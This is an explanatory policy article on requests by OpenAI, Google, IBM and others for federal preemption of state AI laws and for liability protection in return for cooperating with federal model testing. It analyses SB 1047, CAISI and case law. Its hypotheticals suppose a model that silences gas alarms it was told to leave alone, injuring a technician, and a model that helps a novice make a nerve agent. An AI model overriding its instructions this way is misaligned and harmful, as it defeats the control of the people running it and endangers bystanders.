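# AI companies' requests for federal preemption and liability relief in return for cooperation

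## The 2025 request for comments and the legal terms

Companies that build artificial intelligence in the United States have asked the federal government to shield them from state AI laws, and some have also asked for protection from penalties or lawsuits. In March 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed that companies get relief from certain state rules in exchange for cooperating voluntarily with federal agencies. Google, Meta and others also objected to differing state laws, mostly without offering anything in return. The companies made these requests in a public consultation on a national AI plan. The requests depend on two legal terms, preemption and safe harbor, each of which covers several quite different arrangements.

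### The consultation

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI safety. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179. The order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave the White House advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security 180 days to submit an action plan for achieving this.

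The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), published on February 6 on behalf of the White House science office, invited anyone to comment before the government settled its policy. Replies were due by March 15 and could run to no more than fifteen pages. The suggested topics included chips, data centers, export controls, and "regulation and governance," but not state law or liability. However, the notice said one purpose of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, and a company with a complaint about state legislatures could fairly read that as an invitation to raise it.

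The official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 comments. (NITRD is the federal computing-research program whose coordination office ran the consultation.) The law firm Mintz had earlier reported 8,755 in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). That early count was presumably incomplete, since the official total is higher even though the office had removed duplicates and off-topic submissions.

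None of this was binding. The foundation promised only to consider comments, and it warned that responses "are not offers" which the government could accept to form a contract. That warning is standard procurement language, but it fits OpenAI's submission, because an official who liked the proposed exchange could not make it binding by accepting it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed on July 23, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, described it as a policy strategy. A president can use a strategy to direct agencies and signal what he would sign, but a strategy cannot override a state statute. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, wrote that a later executive order had no preemptive force of its own because it was neither an act of Congress nor a regulation that Congress had authorized. The same reasoning applies to an action plan. Even when a valid federal law preempts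 a state law, someone has to raise the issue in court, and companies must keep obeying the state law until a judge rules.

### What preemption displaces

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, either entirely or on a defined subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes its forms. Preemption is *express* when Congress writes it into a statute. In *field* preemption, courts infer that Congress left no room for state law, even without such a clause, because federal regulation of a subject is so thorough or the federal interest in it so dominant. The Supreme Court has found field preemption for nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. *Conflict* preemption arises when a company cannot comply with both federal and state law,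 or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

In early 2025, AI companies had little prospect of relying on field or conflict preemption. Congress had passed no general regulation of AI, so there was no federal scheme to fill the field and very little for a state law to conflict with. The realistic request was for an express preemption clause, whose effect would depend on its wording.

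The wording matters most for the distinction between state regulation and private lawsuits, which talk of "state AI laws" tends to obscure. A state can regulate a company through statutes that its officials enforce, and it also lets injured people sue. Such suits usually rest on tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* describes tort law as largely state law, historically made by judges. The most common tort is negligence. California's Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the state's rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause by a want of "ordinary care or skill". That rule doesn't mention any technology or depend on an AI statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* reports that suits over injuries from health-related AI already rest mainly on state statutes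 and common law, meaning law made by judges.

The choice of a single noun can determine whether a clause that displaces state law on a subject also displaces negligence claims. Adkins and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court normally reads a ban on state "requirements" to include common-law duties, because a damages award implies a standard that the manufacturer should have met. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, a boat safety case, the clause instead barred any state "law or regulation". The Court held that this meant enactments only, and the injured party's claim survived. The boating statute also had a savings clause, a provision that limits its preemptive effect, under which compliance with federal rules did not relieve anyone of common-law liability.

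Two 2026 decisions show how much the results can differ. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after using the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had put no cancer warning on the label. The Supreme Court rejected his claim 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Federal pesticide law bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had reviewed the label, approved it without a cancer warning, and required Monsanto to use it as approved. According to *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026), the two dissenters thought the relevant federal requirement was the general ban on misleading or inadequate labels, which Missouri's rule merely paralleled.

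Six weeks earlier, the Court had reached the opposite result in a trucking case. The relevant statute displaces state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of carriers and freight brokers, which is about as broad as such clauses get, but it makes an exception for states' authority over motor vehicle safety. According to Bloomberg Government's *Freight Brokers May Face State Liability, Supreme Court Says* (2026), the justices held unanimously that this exception preserved a claim that a broker had negligently hired a dangerous carrier.

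The pesticide case is the more useful one for AI, and it suggests that a loose arrangement with the government would not shield a company from liability. Monsanto won because a federal agency had examined the exact wording in dispute and then required the company to use it. A developer that volunteers a model for government testing, and receives neither an approval nor an order, has nothing comparable to show a court unless Congress provides it.

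### Three protections called safe harbor

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from specified legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. Safe harbors differ in which consequences they cover, as a hypothetical case can illustrate.

Suppose a developer sells a model that helps control chemical plants in California. On March 1 its engineers discover that the model sometimes silences gas alarms it was instructed to leave alone. The company reports the fault to a federal agency that week and keeps selling the model while it works on a repair. On April 20 the model silences an alarm at one plant, gas escapes, and a technician suffers permanent lung damage. She sues the developer for negligence, and the state attorney general seeks a fine under a state AI safety statute. Both want the March report because it proves that the developer had known about the fault for seven weeks.

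A confidentiality rule would keep the report from the public and the press. A non-use rule would also stop the attorney general and the technician from using it in court. Both could still bring a case, but they would have to use internal messages or the engineers' testimony to prove what the developer knew, and the technician might never know to look for such evidence.

Protection from penalties would end the attorney general's claim for a fine, but the technician's suit would go ahead with the report in evidence. Legislators quite often deliberately separate regulatory penalties from private damages. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 25514.1* reproduces a California provision under which a business that submits required safety information keeps all its other liability, and its compliance does not count as meeting the duty of care. Without such a provision, regulatory protection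 can extend to the damages case. Adkins and colleagues note that in many states a manufacturer may offer its compliance with regulations as evidence in a product liability suit, and that some courts have treated compliance as conclusive proof that the product was not defective.

Under full protection from lawsuits, by contrast, the technician would lose even if she proved every fact above, and she or her insurers would bear the cost of her injury. Legislators can also write weaker protections that only cap damages or that exclude reckless conduct. The attorney general could still pursue the fine unless the law also barred that.

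In an exchange, the company has to do something to earn the relief. Preemption can produce some of the same results with no conditions. If Congress displaced state AI safety statutes, the fine would disappear even if the developer had never reported anything, but the negligence claim would probably remain. If Congress displaced state "requirements" concerning AI models, the negligence claim might disappear too.

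### SB 1047 and the federal testing institute

The state statute in that example is imaginary, but California came close to enacting a real one. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill was aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), put the threshold at $100 million in training costs. The bill was concerned with mass casualties or incidents causing at least $500 million in damage, so the technician's injury would have been far too small to count.

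Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely and have a written safety and security protocol, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The developer could not release the model, or use it for much beyond testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. From 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to send the attorney general statements of compliance and report safety incidents, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) says were to be reported within 72 hours. The bill barred retaliation against employees who warned the authorities, and a new Board of Frontier Models was to approve the state's regulations, including updates to which models the law covered.

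Commentators disagreed about how much liability this created. The prohibition applied only to *unreasonable* risk, so the California Chamber of Commerce overstated it when it complained in *Artificial Intelligence* that developers would have to guarantee that their models would never result in certain harms. thezvi pointed out that reasonable care was the ordinary common-law standard. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime and that developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

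The companies still had reason to worry. Under negligence law, an injured person generally has to sue and find the evidence. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general bring a civil action and see the unredacted protocol and the auditor's report. A developer that departed from its own protocol would have been creating evidence for the case against it. The bill did include one confidentiality protection, which would have exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's public records law, but the state could still have acted on them.

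OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated August 21. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because their gravest dangers, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, were matters of national security. He also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that states competing for scarce experts would leave federal agencies with less expertise. He accepted a role for the states in narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied, in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), that the company had not criticized a single provision of the bill. This is close to fair, since Kwon disputed California's authority over safety protocols but said almost nothing against what the protocols would contain. The letter also contains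 no request for protection from lawsuits and no proposed bargain. Any such request or proposal came later.

Kwon thought the US AI Safety Institute was among the federal bodies better suited to the work. The institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its job was to test AI models and develop methods for judging their safety. It had no power to make law, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, noted in a reply to the 2025 request that Just Security excerpted. OpenAI had already endorsed a Senate bill to give the institute the backing of Congress. In the 2025 consultation, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was among those who wanted the administration to keep the institute and put its authority into statute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, so the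 March submissions use the old name and later proposals use the new one.

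## What OpenAI offered and what other companies asked for

Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the company's submission to the White House science office on March 13. He put the proposal on state law first of five, ahead of export controls and copyright, and gave it little more than a page. That is too short for a statute, and OpenAI did not try to draft one, but the wording is specific enough to determine how the proposal would apply in some cases.

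### The terms of the exchange

OpenAI called its proposal a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" on national security. The Commerce Department would run it with the White House's AI adviser, "perhaps by reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. The government would give companies relief from state law in return for their cooperation. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could provide that relief.

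The companies' side of the exchange is the vaguer one. They would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis," and the government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate." Presumably, "learnings" are what a company has found out about its models' dangers and abilities, and "access" means letting federal testers use the models. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) describes the offer simply as voluntary access to models. Lehane mentioned testing facilities on secure federal premises. He did not specify whether testers would get a model before its release, whether they could examine its inner workings or only put questions to it, or who would judge what was "appropriate."

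Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that most of the top developers, including OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration that the government could test their models. The exchange might have given the government little it did not already have. In OpenAI's defense, a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, and relief from state law would have given it a reason to keep the promise.

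Lehane said companies would get a single "front door" to the federal government, so that a developer would not have to deal separately with each security and economic agency. They would receive tools and classified intelligence about threats that frontier models make worse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about foreign governments that spy on AI companies. They would also get easier routes to government contracts, fewer barriers to their own security research, and "strong protections" for any information they shared.

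OpenAI did not say how far the strong protection in that last promise would go. It might only keep a report like the one about the silenced gas alarms out of the newspapers, or it might also keep the report out of court, where the injured technician needs it.

Agencies could provide nearly all of these benefits without affecting state law. The last one listed is the exception. OpenAI asked the government to give participating companies "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security." Its one example of such a regulation was California's SB 1047.

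### How much state law the offer covered

OpenAI's proposal opens by asking for private-sector relief from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Companies and industry groups frequently cited a tracker that listed nearly 800 bills in the consultation, according to *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

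A count of AI-related bills includes any bill on deepfakes, hiring software or chatbots for children. A law that displaced only rules on frontier model security would not affect any of those. OpenAI's one example, SB 1047, was not among the 781 because it had failed the year before. It still indicates that OpenAI had in mind rules requiring safety protocols, outside audits and incident reports for the most capable models.

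OpenAI's proposal also varies on who would get relief. The opening refers to "the private sector," and the operative sentence refers to "participating companies." Between the two, OpenAI asked the government to "guarantee" that state legislation would not undermine America's lead in innovation, without limiting the request to particular types of legislation or companies. In his cover letter, Lehane also objected to "industry-wide" state laws, some of them modeled on the European Union's AI rules. The company's public summary, OpenAI (2025), mentions only "overly burdensome state laws."

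The narrow reading is better because the operative sentence is the only place where OpenAI specified what a participant would receive. On that reading, OpenAI justified the exchange by the burden of hundreds of differing bills but offered relief only from those on a single subject. A member of Congress who wanted a much broader bill could have quoted the opening to support it.

### Three cases

Suppose a developer gives federal testers an unreleased model in May. In June the testers warn that it can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a nerve agent. The developer releases the model in July without changing it. A state attorney general then sues under a statute like SB 1047 that forbids releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

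Under OpenAI's terms, the developer would probably win. It shared the model, so it has a good claim to be a participating company, and the statute is the sort of rule that the exchange would displace. No clause requires a participant to fix a fault, delay a release or even reply to the testers. Federal agencies would coordinate technical standards for safeguarding models, but Lehane did not propose making them mandatory. He wrote in the cover letter that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't," but OpenAI did not make this a condition of the exchange. A legislator could do so, so that a company that ignored a serious warning would lose its protection.

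A company that claims to be a participant is only probably one, because OpenAI never defined participation. A company might qualify by sharing every model before release, or by sharing one model once. If one is enough, a developer could share a harmless model and withhold a dangerous one. OpenAI also did not specify in the proposal the grounds for removing a company, who could remove it, or whether a company that quits would keep its protection for models it had already released.

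In the second case, a participating developer sells a tool, built on its frontier model, that ranks job applicants. The tool consistently ranks older applicants lower, and a state sues under a new law against biased hiring software. The operative sentence would not protect the developer, because age bias in hiring has nothing to do with frontier model security. That fits OpenAI's letter of August 2024, in which Jason Kwon accepted that states could legislate on bias in hiring. The opening, however, suggests that the developer would be protected, because the hiring law would have begun as one of the AI-related bills from which companies were to get relief. If the state instead sued under an old civil rights statute that never mentions AI, the opening would not cover the suit either.

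The third case, the technician's own suit for negligence, is the hardest to decide. She relies only on the developer's general duty to take ordinary care, not on any regulation. A statute that copied OpenAI's word "regulations" would probably not preempt her suit, just as similar wording did not preempt the suit in *Sprietsma*, the boat case. A general duty of care also does not "focus on" frontier models.

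However, OpenAI asked for "liability protections *including* preemption," so preemption was apparently one of several protections. Lehane did not name the others. In his next sentence, he complains of the uncertainty that "some state-based liability regimes" create, and negligence law is one such regime. On the narrow reading, he may have meant only statutes like SB 1047, which would have created liability through suits by the attorney general. Both readings are reasonable. The technician gets her trial under the narrow reading, but under the broad one she could lose no matter what she proved. OpenAI also did not mention intermediate options, such as a cap on damages or an exception for reckless conduct.

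### The other submissions

IBM (2025) filed on February 28, Anthropic (2025) on March 6, and TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology executives, on March 11. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is dated the same day as OpenAI's submission. A day later, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarized the requests of their employer, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that presents itself as the champion of start-ups. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* summarized Microsoft's filing, and the PYMNTS article also covered Meta's.

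| Filer | Relief sought | For whom | Was cooperation a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Preemption of state rules on frontier model security; undefined "liability protections" | Participating companies | Yes, but with no stated minimum |
| TechNet | Federal guardrails that preempt "restrictive" state rules; a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development | Apparently all developers | Yes for the guardrails, no for the moratorium |
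| Google | Preemption of state laws that affect frontier models; no developer responsibility for misuse by others | All developers | No |
| IBM | Preemption of state AI legislation in general | All companies | No |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, for Andreessen Horowitz | Federal, not state, regulation of the market for AI models | All developers, with start-ups in mind | No |
| Meta, according to PYMNTS | An end to fragmented state rules | Not reported | None reported |
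| Microsoft, according to Axios and PYMNTS | None reported | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Anthropic | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Two days before OpenAI made its proposal, TechNet had suggested a voluntary partnership in which government and companies would share "learnings and access, where appropriate," on security threats, in return for federal guardrails that would displace state rules. The quoted phrase also appears in OpenAI's proposal, so the two probably have a common origin. OpenAI's proposal would have protected only participants, which gives each company a reason to join. Under TechNet's, federal guardrails would apparently displace state rules for everyone, so a company could stay out of the partnership and still benefit. However, TechNet expected federal guardrails, while OpenAI proposed no binding federal rules.

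TechNet also asked for a "moratorium on state legislation related specifically to the development of frontier AI models," according to Axios. The moratorium would last until the country adopted national standards, so it could last indefinitely if Congress and the agencies never agreed on any. Its subject was fairly narrow, and TechNet would have let states deal with high-risk consumer products where existing rules left a clear gap. A state could probably have kept its hiring law if it could show such a gap.

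The association also suggested ways to reward cooperation without displacing any state law. It proposed tax credits or grants for companies that take part in voluntary safety testing, and preference in government contracts for companies that already have testing agreements with the government. It also recommended "safe harbors" so that the industry could test and share good practices, but it did not say what they would protect a company from.

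Google asked for preemption without offering anything in exchange. It wanted to preempt state laws that "affect" frontier models, which is broader than OpenAI's wording, "focus on." For example, a hiring law affects a frontier model whenever an employer's screening tool runs on one. Elsewhere in the filing, Google described its target as state laws on frontier AI *development*, which would not cover the hiring law. Google also wanted the Commerce Department to offer voluntary evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but it did not make preemption depend on them.

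Google proposed something closer to an exchange with foreign governments. A developer would submit its most capable models to testing by its home government, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own tests. Under this arrangement, called deemed compliance, a government treats a company that has met another government's rules as having met its own. Google did not suggest the same arrangement between the federal government and the states.

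Google made a separate request on liability in the part of its filing about international policy. It wrote, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* took this to mean that Google did not want to be held responsible if someone used one of its future models to create a new pathogen. The surrounding passage is about how a government should divide any new legal duties among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users, so Google may not have been asking for a change in negligence law. But Google also wrote that liability should follow control, and its sentence on misuse makes no exception for developers that knew of the danger.

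That omission would matter a lot in the nerve-agent case. If someone used the released model to make the poison and the victims sued, they could argue under an ordinary negligence rule that a careful developer would have heeded the testers' warning. But Google's principle, applied literally, would not hold the developer responsible, because a user committed the misuse. The technician at the chemical plant would have a stronger claim, because nobody misused the model that injured her. The model did not follow its instructions, and the company that trained it had the most control over that.

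IBM wanted to displace more state law than either OpenAI or Google did. It asked the administration to work with Congress on a bill that "preempts state AI legislation," not limited to frontier models, and urged quick action because some state bills could take effect in 2026. The federal law would replace state rules with light transparency and documentation requirements. IBM thought regulation should focus on high-risk uses of AI, but it preferred voluntary impact assessments and bias testing to mandatory outside audits. So the state's case over the hiring tool would probably disappear, and the federal law might leave the company to check its own product for bias.

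Andreessen Horowitz proposed a different division of authority. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that the federal government should regulate the national market for models, while states should police "harmful conduct within their borders." They wanted lawmakers to punish harm rather than regulate how models are built, partly because they thought a start-up without a lawyer could not cope with complicated reporting rules. In their view, existing law has no exceptions for AI, and using AI does not excuse a violation. Their approach would rule out a statute like SB 1047, which regulates development, but the age-discrimination claim should survive, and so in principle should the technician's suit. The summary contains no request for a shield against lawsuits.

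Most of Meta's filing argued for open models, which anyone can download, and against export controls on them, according to Platformer, which obtained the filing from the company. Meta also warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, PYMNTS reported, but neither account describes a particular preemption clause or an offer of cooperation. PYMNTS and Axios listed no request from Microsoft about state law. Their summaries focused on electricity, data, skills and protection against AI fraud, but they were short, so they are weak evidence that Microsoft had no view on state law.

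PYMNTS found that support for federal preemption extended beyond AI developers to Uber and the bank JPMorgan Chase. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a close reading of 45 of the submissions, concluded that industry gave priority to preemption but did not "speak in unison." It described traditional suppliers of business technology as frequent advocates of responsible AI, and frontier developers and internet platforms as more intent on speed. This division does not predict much about companies' positions on state law, since IBM, a traditional supplier, made the broadest request for preemption.

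Anthropic did not ask for preemption or liability relief in its filing. It wanted many of the same things from the federal government as OpenAI did, including classified channels for sharing threat intelligence, faster security clearances, and a Commerce Department institute able to test models. It had already signed an agreement with the institute and had taken part in voluntary testing with the American and British governments. At least one developer, then, was willing to cooperate at the time without relief from state law.

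Anthropic was also willing to accept a federal duty that OpenAI had left out. It wrote that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. Under that requirement, the developer in the nerve-agent case would have had to test its model whether or not it wanted to join a partnership. But Anthropic did not propose blocking a model's release because of a bad result.

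## The arguments for the exchange and the objections

To accept OpenAI's proposal, an official in 2025 had to believe four things: that differing state laws were slowing American companies and so helping China; that the federal government could judge the risks of frontier models better than the states could; that companies would not cooperate fully without some relief in return; and that such an exchange had a precedent and Washington could deliver it. The claim about federal expertise has the best support, and the claim that companies needed an incentive has held up worst since 2025.

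### State laws and competition with China

Lehane listed American state law among four advantages that China had over the United States in AI. He argued that state AI laws are easier to enforce against American developers than against Chinese ones. That is plausible, especially for open models. California can fine a company with offices in San Francisco, but it would struggle to collect from a developer in Hangzhou whose model anyone can download.

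*What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen, 2025), an article for The Verge, quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank. His evidence that state AI laws were a burden was mostly the number of bills. Thierer could not name another subject on which legislators had introduced 800 bills in the first 70 days of a year, and called it "unprecedented for policy, period." A tracking firm put the total at 893 bills in 48 states, compared with 734 in all of 2024.

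Thierer made a better argument in the podcast *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2025). The state bills defined "artificial intelligence" and "high risk" differently, and some did not define them at all. Many also required impact assessments. A small company might manage one such law but not dozens. The host, Kevin Frazier, compared AI laws with state privacy laws, which mostly push in the same direction and so tend to add to one another. But if two states disagree about what counts as discriminatory output from a model, a company may be unable to satisfy both.

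The obvious objection is that most of these bills were only proposals, and OpenAI was asking for relief from state rules "if and when enacted," as Insurance Journal put it. Many also had nothing to do with frontier models. One that Nguyen mentioned even encouraged using AI to search school libraries for objectionable content.

TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reported that only "a handful" of states had passed comprehensive AI rules. Governors were also vetoing some bills. Newsom had rejected SB 1047, and on March 24, eleven days after OpenAI's submission, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia rejected a broad AI bill, partly because of its effect on small businesses. Thierer welcomed Youngkin's veto as a sign that some states were having second thoughts, which would mean that the states were dealing with part of the problem themselves.

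Supporters of preemption can reply that companies have to plan for laws before they pass, and that one large state is enough to cause trouble. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer, argued in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) that California could in effect set AI policy for the whole country because the leading developers are based there. He may be right, but this is a different complaint from the one about fifty conflicting sets of rules, since companies would have a single set that they dislike.

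Lehane wrote that state laws "may hinder our economic competitiveness," but neither he nor anyone else in this debate estimated the cost or the delay. Dean Ball, of the libertarian Mercatus Center, told Nguyen that nearly everyone trying to influence policy in Washington had noticed that China was "a good way to get people to pay attention." The argument could still be right, but there is also a risk in the other direction. Jason Corso, a computer scientist and start-up founder, told TechTarget that the public is already skeptical of AI and that further problems could reduce its trust and slow adoption.

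The argument about differing state laws is most convincing for a small company that sells hiring or lending software in thirty states. It is less convincing for a frontier developer facing rules on model security, because no state had enacted a law like SB 1047 as of March 2025. Yet the operative sentence of OpenAI's proposal offered relief only from rules on model security.

### Who can judge frontier risks

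Some risks are hard for a state to assess. To decide whether a model gives a novice real help with a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps most people fail at, and much of that knowledge is classified. Jason Kwon made a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024. Roberts called the states "ill-equipped" for a technology so closely tied to national security. He pointed out that eight Democratic members of Congress had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

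Frazier noted that state attorneys general often have no technical staff for AI. They occasionally call outside experts, or wait for a trade association or advocacy group to lobby them. He wanted states to consider paying for an in-house technologist, which would help with ordinary consumer cases but not with classified weapons research.

CAISI, the federal testing body, has done work that an attorney general's office would be unlikely to match, which supports the claim about expertise. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave the testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across the government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

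But the federal testers in the nerve-agent case would have no rule to enforce, so they could do less than California's attorney general even though they would know more. Ball, who had thought a good deal about preemption, told Nguyen that OpenAI's version "confuses me a little bit." Nguyen pointed out that OpenAI had proposed no national framework to replace the state laws. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, likewise noted that the voluntary partnership would not set rules.

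Some supporters of preemption would have accepted it without federal standards. Roberts suggested that Congress might write standards for frontier models or might "simply prevent the states from doing so without any federal standards." Others wanted something to replace state laws. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation told TechTarget that the lack of a unified national approach was "ineffective and duplicative," but she also wanted the federal government to make sure that standards existed.

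Classified information is also relevant to only some of the requirements a state might impose. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack post by nomadsvagabonds, makes this point in criticizing a letter that OpenAI sent to Newsom in August 2025. The post agrees that California should not test models against classified biological threats. But the state does not need classified information to make a company publish its safety protocol and report serious incidents, or to stop it from retaliating against whistleblowers.

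It was also unclear whether the federal experts would remain. Meyer wrote in March 2025 that the Trump administration had "gutted" the AI Safety Institute through mass firings, and Frazier wondered whether it would disappear. The institute survived and has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name.

By late 2026 the concern was the center's independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even a highly competent tester can be under pressure from officials who want a particular result. A state law enforced by a separately elected attorney general provides some protection against that pressure, and preemption would remove that protection.

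Thierer's comments show how a federal process can disappoint people who wanted one. In the 2025 podcast, he treated frontier models as a federal matter, perhaps one for the AI Safety Institute. In August 2026, the White House agreed on a voluntary review process with the leading developers but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, quoted Thierer calling it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors enforceable federal rules, also objected to the secrecy. It said a rulebook for protecting the public could not work if only the companies had read it.

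### Whether companies need an incentive

In an interview with Bloomberg that Insurance Journal carried, Lehane said part of the incentive for working with the federal testers ought to be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff," which he expected to be much worse than anything federal.

One reasonable argument for the exchange is that fewer companies will be careful if the law leaves careful companies worse off. Testing takes up engineers' time, can delay a release, and creates records that can be used against the company. The developer in the chemical plant case reported its fault in March and so gave the technician and the attorney general their best evidence, while a competitor that never looked for faults would have had nothing to hand over.

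However, the companies had already been cooperating without relief. In July 2023, seven of them gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments meant to ensure that their products were safe before release, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began testing partnerships with the government in 2024. So when Lehane wrote to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI was already doing the main thing it said companies should receive an incentive to do.

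In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI, which had renegotiated its earlier agreements. NIST's announcement describes testing, joint research and information sharing, but no relief from state law or lawsuits.

In June 2026, Mickle, Tan and Frenkel reported in the New York Times article *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models for voluntary review, citing four people familiar with the administration's request to the company. Singh, reporting for Reuters the same day, attributed the claim to the Times and did not confirm it independently. He did obtain a statement from Meta, which did not dispute the claim and said it hoped "to sign the agreement soon."

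Meta has since moved closer to the others. It attended the White House meeting on August 4, and Nolan reported that the companies there accepted the unpublished review process, under which a developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that on September 29 Meta also signed a set of commitments on internal controls and outside audits, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that the commitments were voluntary. Neither step is a testing agreement with CAISI, and Meta does not appear to have announced one. Still, Meta, the last holdout, was cooperating in some form even though Congress had not given it any relief from state law.

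OpenAI's defenders could object that "voluntary" cooperation had become less voluntary by 2026. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this argument to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. She said that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, its developer has no real room to refuse. Anthropic faced such a demand in June. According to Mickle and colleagues, the company had given the administration its new model, Fable 5, for review, and the White House later gave it less than 90 minutes to close access to the model.

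So the 2026 agreements are poor evidence of what companies would do if left alone. The 2023 commitments and 2024 partnerships are better evidence, because the government was applying much less pressure then. If pressure does explain the 2026 agreements, the government had a way to get cooperation without displacing any state law, although Anthropic might object to that method.

Nolan reported that some smaller developers and makers of open models worried that customers would prefer models they saw as "government-approved." If they are right, testing also gives a company a commercial advantage, even if Congress never acts.

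Relief might still persuade a reluctant company to join, or persuade companies to give deeper access than they otherwise would, though OpenAI did not promise deeper access.

Most of the burden of the relief would have fallen on parties other than the federal government. The states would have lost authority, and on the broad reading of OpenAI's "liability protections" the technician would have lost her claim. She is not a party to the exchange, and its only direct benefit to her is whatever safety the testing produces. Duball quoted Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, making a related argument about the September 2026 commitments. Pascal said that the public bears the consequences of frontier developers' unsafe decisions, and that reducing the harm requires "robust legal liability" as well as regulation.

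### Precedent and the power to deliver

Lehane wrote that the exchange would "extend the tradition" of companies giving the government information and access in return for relief, but he did not give an example. One possible example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was in force when he wrote.

That act lets a company voluntarily share technical signs of a cyberattack, such as the attacker's internet address, with the federal government and other companies. It protects the company from lawsuits over the sharing itself if the company follows the act's procedures, which include removing personal details unrelated to the threat. The act also exempts the shared material from public records laws and, with some exceptions, stops regulators from using it to take action against the company's lawful activities.

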